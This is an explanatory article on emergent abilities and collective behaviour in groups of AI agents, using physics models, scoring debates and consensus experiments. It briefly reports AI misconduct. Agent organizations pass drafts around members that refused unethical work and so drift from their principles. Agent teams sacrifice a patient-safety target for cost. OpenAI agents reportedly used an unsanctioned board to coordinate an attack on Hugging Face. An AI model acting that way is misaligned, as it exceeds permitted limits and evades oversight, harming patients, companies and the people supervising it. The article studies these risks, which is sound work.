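# Emergence in autonomous multi-agent systems: how sudden abilities and collective behaviour arise, and how far they can be predicted and bounded

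## What does emergence mean for a group of AI agents?

A system of many interacting parts shows emergence when the whole has properties that an observer would not find by examining the parts one at a time. Flocks of birds, traffic jams and market prices are familiar examples, and groups of AI agents are a recent one.

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. Most new agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The model is given a description of the situation and writes the next action, such as a command to run, a file to edit or a message to send. Several agents that affect one another, through messages, shared resources or a common environment, form a multi-agent system.

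Some of these systems are now large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic, with one lead and 999 helpers, each in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual machine) with no internet access. The team was asked to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Staff supplied 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof, told the lead to divide the work, and left the rest to the agents. The team finished in 28.7 hours. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the earlier proof, which took dozens of agents 11 days. The larger team had a slight advantage because it ran a newer model and started with some of the lemmas, but it also worked without the researcher and the purpose-built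 platform that had guided the first attempt.

A group's communication topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as a graph G = (V, E), where the nodes V are the agents and the edges E are the links between them. The Fermat team was nominally a star with the lead at its centre, but all the agents also had access to one database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, so a helper's note could reach any other member. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built a stricter star, with one project manager and eight coders who had no links among themselves. This star had 8 links, while a fully connected group of nine would have 36. Even these coders could influence one another through the shared folder of files they worked in.

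### From "more is different" to weak emergence

The physicist Anderson (1972) argued in *More Is Different* that large aggregates of particles have new properties that can't be extrapolated from those of a few particles. He accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the world from them.

He illustrates this with increasingly large molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid, and its nitrogen atom passes through the base to the other side about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms from a living organism never inverts. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the sugar stays in one of the states they allow, so a chemist also has to specify its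 handedness, which is of no use in describing ammonia.

Anderson cautioned that a change from one such state of matter to another is mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely many parts, which real objects only approximate. He also doubted that the way complexity arises in simple matter has a useful parallel in biology or culture. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a reason for that doubt. Complicated structure in matter comes from interactions among simple, nearly identical atoms, whereas organisms, economies and language models have absorbed structure from a complicated environment. Krakauer and colleagues argue that a claim of emergence in this second group has to identify both the large-scale property and the local mechanism behind it. Agents built on language models belong to the second group. If a team of them settles into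 an orderly division of labour, the order may come as much from the model's training text about human teams as from the agents' interactions.

Bedau (1997) turned the idea into a definition in *Weak Emergence*. The definition applies to a system S of small parts, with a rule D that fixes each part's next state, usually from its neighbours' states. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if one can derive it from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D step by step and observing the result. The external conditions are the starting state plus any outside inputs and chance events.

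Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment before, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. One pattern of five cells, the glider, regains its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal, so anyone can say where a lone glider will be after four million steps without running anything. Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, throws out debris and gliders in all directions, and the only known way to learn whether it grows for ever is to run it. (It does not. The number of living cells stops changing after 1,103 steps.)

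Some philosophers object that this describes only the limits of our knowledge, not the system itself, an objection that *Strengthening Weak Emergence* traces to Wilson (2013). Bedau argued in the original paper that the test is whether a shortcut exists, even if nobody has found it. If none exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system. On either view, predicting a team of agents without a shortcut takes more work the further ahead one looks. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so a single run shows one possible history and a forecast requires many runs. Usually nobody can show that no shortcut exists, so calling a team's behaviour weakly emergent is a provisional judgement.

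Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, reserves the term "strong emergence" for facts that nobody could deduce from the lower level even in principle, and finds one clear case, consciousness. A group of agents' behaviour follows from its models, their inputs and some random draws, so research on such groups needs only weak emergence. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also uses the weak sense, because it defines emergent behaviour as something one cannot deduce from the behaviour of single components but adds that it arises through their interaction.

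Emergence does not have to be sudden. For Krakauer and colleagues, the minimum is a coarse-graining, a description with fewer variables that still predicts. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by quantities such as mass and pressure and ignores individual molecules. This is compatible with Bedau's view that simulation is the only way to derive the behaviour of the whole from its parts, because a short description found by watching the whole need not follow by any short argument from the rule for the parts. Economists forecast recessions, imperfectly, from interest rates and unemployment without tracking each household. Similarly, the behaviour of a team of agents could be practically impossible to derive from its members and still fairly easy to forecast, given the right variables.

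### Abilities, behaviours and structures

A group of agents can develop an emergent ability (something it can do), behaviour (something it tends to do) or structure (a lasting pattern of roles, links or conventions among its members). All three appear in one set of experiments.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to organizations of agents running the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents were consultants answering a client, and each scenario was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. One client, a regional bank, wanted a larger market share and higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. Another language model graded each proposal for business value and for adherence to the principles on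 which the developer had trained the agents. The organizations did better on business value, an ability, and worse on adherence to the principles, a behaviour. On a seven-point ethics scale, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, scored 2.92 points higher than organizations running it. Excluding cases where single agents refused the job outright, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human ratings of 74 proposals agreed only moderately with the automatic grades (a rank correlation of 0.57), but they showed the same gap.

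The transcripts also show a structure forming. When some agents in an organization declined to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed drafts among themselves, and the agent that assembled the final proposal became less likely to refuse. Nobody had designed this bypass, but it changed the topology in use and so the behaviour of the whole organization. Structures can also add to what a group can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face.

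What a researcher has to measure depends on whether an ability, a behaviour or a structure has emerged. One success in a hundred attempts is enough to establish an ability. Some abilities depend on information that no member holds alone, which information theorists call synergy. A behaviour is a rate, so estimating it takes many runs. A structure may leave no trace in the output and show up only in the record of who contacted whom.

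### A vocabulary from the concert hall

Applause is a convenient example for introducing the terms physicists use to describe how a group changes state. After a good performance, an audience claps at random for a while, then quickly falls into unison. The unison later dissolves and may return. In *Physics of the rhythmic applause*, Néda, Ravasz and colleagues (2000) studied 47 recordings from theatres and opera houses in Romania and Hungary and explained the clapping with a model by the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto.

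In the model, each of N spectators is like the hand of a clock that claps whenever it passes the top of the dial. Spectator k has a position φₖ and a natural tempo ωₖ. The average of all the hands, as arrows, has a direction ψ and a length q. If the hands point every way, q is 0, and if they all point the same way, q is 1. This q is the group variable, a single number that describes the whole audience. Every spectator also drifts towards the others with a strength K:

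dφₖ/dt = ωₖ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(φⱼ − φₖ) = ωₖ + K q sin(ψ − φₖ)

The right-hand form shows the feedback, because the pull on each spectator grows with q. The more people clap together, the harder it is for the rest to stay out of step. A spectator can lock on to the common beat only if their own tempo differs from it by no more than K q, so a wide spread of tempos needs a strong pull. For very large N, Kuramoto's model has an exact threshold for K, proportional to the spread. The clapping stays incoherent when K is below this threshold, and q settles at a positive value when K is above it. K and the spread of tempos are control parameters, quantities whose gradual change can carry the system across a threshold.

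An attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions that lead to it. In a simpler version of the clapping example, suppose each person claps whenever at least a third of the audience is clapping and stops otherwise. Silence and full applause are then both attractors, and the border between their basins is at one third. When the share of people clapping is near that border, a few people can decide the outcome for everybody. A phase transition is a change in the attractors themselves as a control parameter crosses a threshold, as when incoherent clapping stops being stable.

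Néda and colleagues asked 73 students to clap alone, first as they would after a good performance and then as they would in rhythmic applause. The rhythmic clapping was about half as fast, and the spread of tempos was 2.5 times smaller. Slowing down therefore lowers the threshold for unison until the pull the spectators already exert on each other is enough to reach it. But slow clapping makes less noise on average, so keen spectators speed up to make more, which spreads the tempos out again and breaks the unison. In a simulation of 70 spectators with K fixed, halving the tempos produced unison and raising them again ended it. Nobody measured K in a real audience, so the agreement between the simulation and real applause is qualitative.

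In Kuramoto's model, q rises continuously from zero as K passes the threshold. On this account, the applause in the hall synchronised abruptly because the spectators abruptly changed tempo, while the strength of their influence on one another did not suddenly change. An observer who watched only q could easily look for such a change in influence. Synchrony also depends on the topology of who can hear whom. Néda and colleagues remark that huge open-air concerts usually produce no clear rhythmic applause, because distant spectators cannot hear each other.

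For a group of agents, the group variable might be the share that holds one opinion, and the control parameters might be the number of agents or how strongly each follows the majority. The analogy is limited because the model reduces each spectator to one number going round a dial, while an agent carries a long history of text. Agent teams are also small by the standards of physics. Hands pointing at random still give an average length of about 0.1 for 70 spectators and 0.3 for nine, so a team of nine shows some apparent agreement even before its members influence each other, which blurs the threshold.

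### Why tests of single agents are not enough

Developers mostly test a model as one agent dealing with one user, but Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* warns that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the difference by having their nine-agent team, and single agents running the same model, build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. With 28 cases among 100 test patients, meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had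 to choose between the targets, and the teams leaned towards saving money. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and only about one for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. An operator could not have predicted the team's behaviour from the single agent's, or the gap on one task from the gap on the other.

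The cause is fairly clear in hindsight, because agents in teams kept to their assigned pieces, checked the finished program for harm less often, and tended to leave any harm they found for somebody else to deal with. The manager had also split the job into modules, so a coder worked from different instructions than a lone agent did. The experiment therefore compares two whole arrangements, which is the comparison that matters to an operator, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of agents.

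*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes running all the agents together, set up as they will be in use, in a controlled environment over many rounds, because failures of this kind take time to develop and spread. This is in effect Bedau's simulation, with the real agents' behaviour as the rule. The test is expensive, and its result holds for the configuration tested, so adding an agent or a link between agents may require another run.

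Emergence therefore raises problems of cause, prediction and bounds. When a group changes, an investigator has to find out which interaction produced the change, and the applause shows how easily a visible jump can be attributed to the wrong one. Predictions have to be based on the members, smaller groups or early signs, and the teams in question may be too small or too varied for the physics to apply cleanly. Bounds differ from predictions because someone who cannot foresee what a thousand agents will do may still be able to guarantee that they will not do certain things. For example, it may be possible to guarantee that they will not reach the internet from a sealed sandbox, provided that the list of channels out of the sandbox is complete.

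## Is a sudden jump in ability real or an effect of measurement?

A sudden jump in measured ability can come from a change in the system or from the way researchers score it. Researchers began debating this in 2022 about single language models, and most of their arguments also apply to groups of agents.

### The dispute over single models

Language models improve smoothly as they grow when measured by their loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected abilities that did not improve smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This definition compares models of different sizes, whereas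 weak emergence compares a whole with its parts.

For three-digit addition, Krakauer and colleagues report scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 still scored no better than chance at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change to either.

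Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), traced many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

and a steady rise in p becomes a steep rise in accuracy when L is large. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), simply falls in proportion to the error rate. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to complete 50 steps without a mistake:

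| Reliability per step | Expected mistakes | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

On a 50-step task where every step must be right, raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts its mistakes by a factor of ten and multiplies its success rate by more than a hundred. Small tests exaggerate the jump. At 90% per step, the agent would fail all of 100 attempts about 60% of the time, and the tester might conclude that it cannot do the task at all.

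Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by roughly how many digits were wrong, and the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough measure.

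The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. If mistakes cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the other tasks have none, so the real curve is less steep than p^L. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than the formula predicts.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved while accuracy stayed near chance. They argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since a model scores nothing on a question until the right option becomes its most probable one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general argument that a recorded result can jump even when the underlying score rises smoothly, if the tester records only whether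 the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

### Jumps that remain

Some thresholds remain after a change of measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and plotted their results on 12 tests against loss instead of model size. On eight tests, the models improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematics problems), models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

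For the exam questions, the threshold was still there when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right answer. The Brier score, which is also continuous, improved earlier. But it adds up squared errors over all the options, so a model can improve it by spreading its probability more evenly, without learning which option is right. Performance climbed gradually once the models had passed the threshold, so the curve bends there rather than jumping.

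Chance in training explains other cases. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting parameters. In one experiment, they reset the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies fell into two clusters. Copies in one cluster scored near zero because they had not learned the multiple-choice format, while those in the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The clusters also appeared in the loss, so they were not caused by the scoring method.

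In a similar experiment on addition, each copy either learned the skill or didn't, but the probability of learning it mostly rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so the size at which they see a jump depends on chance. There was also an abrupt minimum size below which no copy learned the skill, but it was well below the size at which most copies did.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt improvements, because the total loss is an average over many examples. If a model improves abruptly on different examples at different times, the average still falls smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated the loss by example and by the direction in which the parameters were moving. This let them pick out single skills, such as carrying a digit in addition, that a model had learned abruptly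 while its total loss hardly changed. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) found an abrupt change from fragments to whole words in a tiny model trained on Shakespeare. They could see the change clearly in the word statistics but not in the loss.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Which jumps in behaviour reflect an equally abrupt change inside the model is still an open question. Behaviour can jump even when the internal change is gradual. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time and then suddenly generalises, but the circuit responsible grows gradually during the long period of poor performance.

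### Why a smooth cause does not make a jump harmless

Smooth improvement in a model's reliability per step makes a dangerous ability predictable only for someone who can measure that reliability and knows how many steps the task has. This limits Schaeffer's suggestion, in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities in larger models. For users and attackers, what matters is whether the whole task succeeds. A proof with one false step is invalid, and a break-in that requires opening 50 locks fails if one stays shut. A company that counted only successful break-ins would see almost none until a modest gain in reliability per step made them routine.

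An agent can also become practical for attackers while it is still too unreliable for ordinary users. An agent that is 90% reliable per step is useless to someone who needs a 50-step job done on the first try. But an attacker who can attempt a job of that length 200 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes.

### Majority votes

A group can add a threshold of its own. Suppose that N agents, where N is odd, vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

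Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than N/2,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N. The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that this approaches 1 as the group grows if p is above one half, and 0 if p is below it. If each agent's accuracy moves from 45% to 55%, a majority of 101 agents goes from about 16% correct to about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 goes from under 0.1% to over 99.9%. The steep part of the curve is about 1/√N wide. With 1,001 agents, a rise in individual accuracy from 48.4% to 51.6% is enough to take the majority from 16% to 84%.

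The agents in this calculation do not influence each other, and the share who are right rises only from 45% to 55%. The jump comes entirely from the voting rule, but it has real consequences for anyone who acts on the vote.

Real agents rarely err independently, especially when they all run the same model. If the errors of any two of N agents have a correlation of ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would among N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents, which is never more than 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, a group of 1,001 is equivalent in this respect to about ten independent agents. If the errors are correlated because some questions are harder for every agent, a standard model of shared difficulty predicts that the majority vote of 1,001 agents goes from about 38% correct to about 62%, and adding more agents hardly changes these figures.

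De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that in the extreme case where a shared leaning decides the answers, agreement among N agents is no better evidence than one agent's answer repeated N times. De Nobili also holds that agreement is informative when it comes from the agents influencing one another. This is doubtful for a vote, because agents that copy their neighbours also have correlated errors. Influence should improve a vote only if the agents pass on evidence or arguments that the others lack.

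### Three tests of a true transition

A voting rule can produce a jump by itself, so a jump alone is not enough evidence that the group has changed state. Three findings would support that claim: the jump still appears under a continuous measure, it sharpens predictably as the group grows, and it shows hysteresis, meaning that when conditions are reversed, the group does not change back at the point where the change began.

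For a group, a suitable continuous measure is often the share of agents that hold an opinion, rather than the majority's verdict. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tracked the difference between the shares of two camps, which ranges from −1 to 1. Their groups of 50 agents, running the 2025 model Gemma 3 27B, chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. At each step, one agent saw the opinions of all the others and chose again. When 30% of the agents began on the side of self-identification, some runs ended close to 1 and others close to −1. An average would have fallen between these extremes and described hardly any of the runs. Examining the runs separately therefore matters as much as the choice of measure, as it did for the retrained copies of Qwen.

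The test of size relies on Anderson's point that a change of state is perfectly sharp only with infinitely many parts. In a finite group, the change is spread over a range of the control parameter. For many physical transitions, theory predicts that as the system gets larger, this range shrinks and the fluctuations within it grow, each as a fixed power of the system's size. But the outcome of a majority vote among independent voters also changes more sharply as a power of the number of voters, so sharpening alone is not evidence that agents influence one another. The power also has to fit a theory in which agents influence one another, and even a good fit can be a coincidence.

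De Nobili's experiment contains such an accident. Agents on square grids answered yes or no after seeing the answers of their four nearest neighbours. The control parameter was the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's choice of words is. In the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet, the peak in the fluctuations grows as L^1.75 on a grid that is L sites wide. The exponents for three small language models were 1.02, 1.75 and 2.01. Phi-4 mini's exponent of 1.75 equals the Ising value, but the record of individual updates showed that its answers hardly depended on the neighbours' answers. Its agents shared a preference for one answer, and that preference faded over a narrow range of temperatures.

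The amount of computation required also limits this test. De Nobili needed about a billion model calls to cover roughly a threefold range of grid widths. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), a study of agents that settle on a common word, covers a similarly narrow range of group sizes. Estimating its exponents firmly would require groups at least ten times larger.

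The size of a system can also move a threshold. In *WolfSociety* (2026), a simulated financial society collapses once harmful agents exceed a certain fraction of its members. That fraction falls as the society grows, even though the number of harmful agents needed rises. A fraction that does little damage in a small trial may therefore make a larger system collapse. The pattern was the same when fixed rules replaced every call to a language model, so it does not depend on language models.

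Hysteresis is the hardest of these signs to produce by scoring, because the measure stays the same when the change is reversed. De Marzo and colleagues looked for it by adding stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion. As the researchers moved these agents from one side to the other, the group held its position up to a threshold and then switched abruptly. When the researchers reversed the process, the group switched back at a different point. Between the two points, the group could hold either opinion under the same pressure, depending on its past. In one run, 35 stubborn agents converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. But on renewable energy, a group returned to its original view after 225 stubborn agents left.

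These agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the group's past could affect them only through its current opinions. Agents in working teams keep notes and long message histories, which could produce the same loop by themselves. An investigator would have to erase those records and repeat the experiment to find out whether they caused the loop.

A hysteresis loop can also be caused by lag, since anything that responds slowly will trace one if conditions change fast enough. Repeating the experiment more slowly tests for this, because a loop caused only by lag should disappear. In the magnet models in *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026), the loop's area depends on how fast conditions change and not on the size of the system. Small populations can behave differently, because chance may tip them before they reach the threshold. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human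 Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) simulated populations of 500 to 4,000 in which members either rely on AI or work without it, and the switching points came closer to the theoretical ones as the population grew. A loop measured on 50 agents may therefore be narrower than the loop of a large group. *Noise-Induced Collective Memory in Schooling Fish* (2025) reports that random fluctuations can also cause hysteresis, even in a group that never has more than one stable state.

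A missing loop does not rule out a transition either, because continuous transitions normally have none. Physicists distinguish these, such as the onset of unison in Kuramoto's model of clapping, from discontinuous transitions, such as the boiling of water.

Where there is hysteresis, removing the cause may not undo the change. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) models agents that try to track the state of their environment together. Agents that gave a lot of weight to their neighbours' messages could keep one another in the old state after the environment had changed. Letting them send more finely graded messages made the hysteresis loop smaller.

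## Why does a group of agents suddenly agree?

A group can come to agree on something that none of its members has any reason to prefer. In *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave groups of agents a choice between the letters k and z. Neither letter was correct or earned a reward, and half the agents started with each. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents with their current letters, and asked it to choose a letter to support. The prompt described the other agents as "friends" but did not tell the agent to agree with them. The agents had no memory, and the list left out the chosen agent's own letter. The final version of the study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026.

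The choice of letters matters because language models are biased towards some labels. They choose "yes" much more often than "no". Their bias between k and z is slight, and the researchers cancelled it by swapping the two letters at random during each run.

In groups of 50, with each agent choosing about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. Llama 3 70B did so in some runs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. All ten models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so the results for particular models are out of date. Later work still uses the mathematics.

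Suppose that 50 agents always side with the majority of the others, and that 25 hold k and 25 hold z. If the program first picks a holder of k, that agent sees 24 k's and 25 z's, so it switches to z. The group now has 24 k's and 26 z's, and every agent picked from then on sees a majority for z, whichever letter it holds. The first random pick therefore determines which letter all 50 agents end up holding. Real models follow the majority less strictly, and whether agreement spreads among them depends on how strictly they follow it.

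### From one agent's choice to the group's

The group variable is the difference between the two camps' shares,

m = (N₊ − N₋)/N,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents holding the first and second option. An even split gives m = 0, a 60:40 split gives 0.2, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks the first option at each value of m, and fitted the results with

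P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is close to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at −1 and 1. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at very large β it always joins the majority. The curve fitted all ten models well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no measurable majority force.

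The behaviour of the group follows from this curve. In one step, m can change by 2/N. It rises if the program picks a holder of the second option, which has probability (1 − m)/2, and that agent chooses the first. It falls if the program picks a holder of the first option, with probability (1 + m)/2, and that agent chooses the second. Subtracting the second case from the first, and adding up N steps so that each agent chooses once on average, gives the average rate of change per round:

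dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m

The group settles where this rate is zero, at m = tanh(βm). An even split (m = 0) always satisfies the equation, but it may not be stable. When m is small, tanh(βm) is roughly βm, so the lead changes at a rate of about (β − 1)m. The lead therefore shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1.

Suppose a group is split 60:40. With β = 0.8, the next agent joins the majority with a probability of 58%. That is less than the majority's current 60% share, so the lead shrinks and m returns to 0. With β = 1.5, the probability is 65%, and the lead grows until m reaches about 0.86, where 93% of the agents hold the same option. The final value of m rises continuously from zero as β passes 1, as unison does in Kuramoto's model of clapping, but it rises steeply and is already 0.50 at β = 1.1. Agreement can also look sudden in time because the lead grows exponentially at first,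 so a group can seem undecided for a while and then move to one option within a few rounds.

Physicists know these equations as the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet. Each atom is a small magnet that points up or down and responds to the average direction of all the others. Replacing an atom's actual neighbours with the group average is called the mean-field approximation. It is crude for a real magnet, whose atoms respond mainly to those nearby, but it suits this experiment well because each agent sees the whole group. Here it leaves out only chance. Itkin (2026) shows in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that when all agents respond to the same group-wide quantity, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

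### Why large groups stop short of unanimity

A 93% majority is not full agreement. Even in a unanimous group, the next agent to choose breaks ranks with a probability of about e^(−2β), so at any moment roughly N e^(−2β) agents dissent. With β = 2, that is about one agent in a group of 50 and about 20 in a group of 1,000. A lone dissenter soon comes round, and for a moment everyone agrees. For the larger group to agree, all 20 would have to come round at once, and the expected wait for such a coincidence grows exponentially with N. The border lies where the expected number of dissenters is one:

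β = (ln N)/2

This value is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues reached the same condition by comparing the typical size of the group's fluctuations with the distance between its equilibrium and unanimity.

The required β therefore rises with N, while in the models of the first study the actual β fell as the list grew longer. The critical group size is the number of agents at which the required and actual β are equal. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports the published figures as about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or possibly more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. An earlier version of the preprint gave about 50 for Llama 3 70B and 150 for GPT-4o because it used the looser condition β = 1. The evidence is thin at the top of the range,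 as the preprint's average time for GPT-4 Turbo to agree in a group of 1,000 came from a single run.

Unanimity is all-or-nothing, so measuring it can make a gradual decline in agreement look like a collapse. At the limit of 30 agents, β is about 1.7, and the equation still puts 96% of the agents on one side. *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, describes groups beyond the limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. The model doesn't predict this. Its agents have no memory and all see nearly the same list, so a group just past the limit should have a large majority and a few dissenters, with different agents dissenting over time. The majority disappears only when β falls to about 1.

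The comparison with "human scale" is also loose. It relies on Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 relationships. The study did not give people the task it gave the agents, and people in large groups have other ways to agree, such as talking.

### Do newer models have a limit?

Itkin repeated the measurement in 2026 with the original prompt and six models. The majority force of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B again fell as the list grew, while DeepSeek-chat's stayed at about 1.9. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority so reliably at every list length that the fitted β reached its upper limit.

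| Model | Published limit for unanimity | Limit in the 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (retest: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 or more | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 | not tested | none |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Itkin counts any lasting majority as consensus, which requires only that β stay above 1, and warns that the retest overestimates β in small groups. For DeepSeek-chat, a constant β of 1.9 would sustain a 97% majority in a group of any size, but under the stricter condition it would allow unanimity only up to about 45 agents. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 show no limit by either standard.

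Itkin's results suggest that the older models' majority force, β, fell because they had difficulty reading the list of opinions. GPT-4o recognised a 75:25 majority in lists of any length and lost track only of narrow majorities, and its β stopped falling when Itkin added the totals to the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues had instead attributed the decline to the social setting of the question, because even GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time when asked simply for the most frequent letter in a nearly even sequence of 501. Both findings make sense if the older models could count when asked to but did not count when asked for an opinion. In another of Itkin's tests, GPT-4o did no worse on long lists when asked only which opinion was more common, which supports this explanation.

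Later work by the first team supports the retest's findings. In their follow-up on conformity and misalignment, De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and β stayed level or rose slightly. Counting the three models in the retest, six newer models lack the decline in β that gave older models a critical group size. Operators therefore can't rely on a large group to prevent agents from all making the same choice.

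The link with capability is weaker than the main result suggests. Across the ten original models, β at N = 50 correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The critical size also rose with scores on five other measures, including tests of mathematics and programming. But a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, so we can't tell from ten models which ability is responsible. GPT-4o also fits the pattern poorly, because the version tested came out a month after the GPT-4 Turbo version but had less than a tenth of its critical size. The ability to read long lists reliably is a more specific candidate, and Itkin's experiment at least changed it directly.

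### When agents see only part of the group

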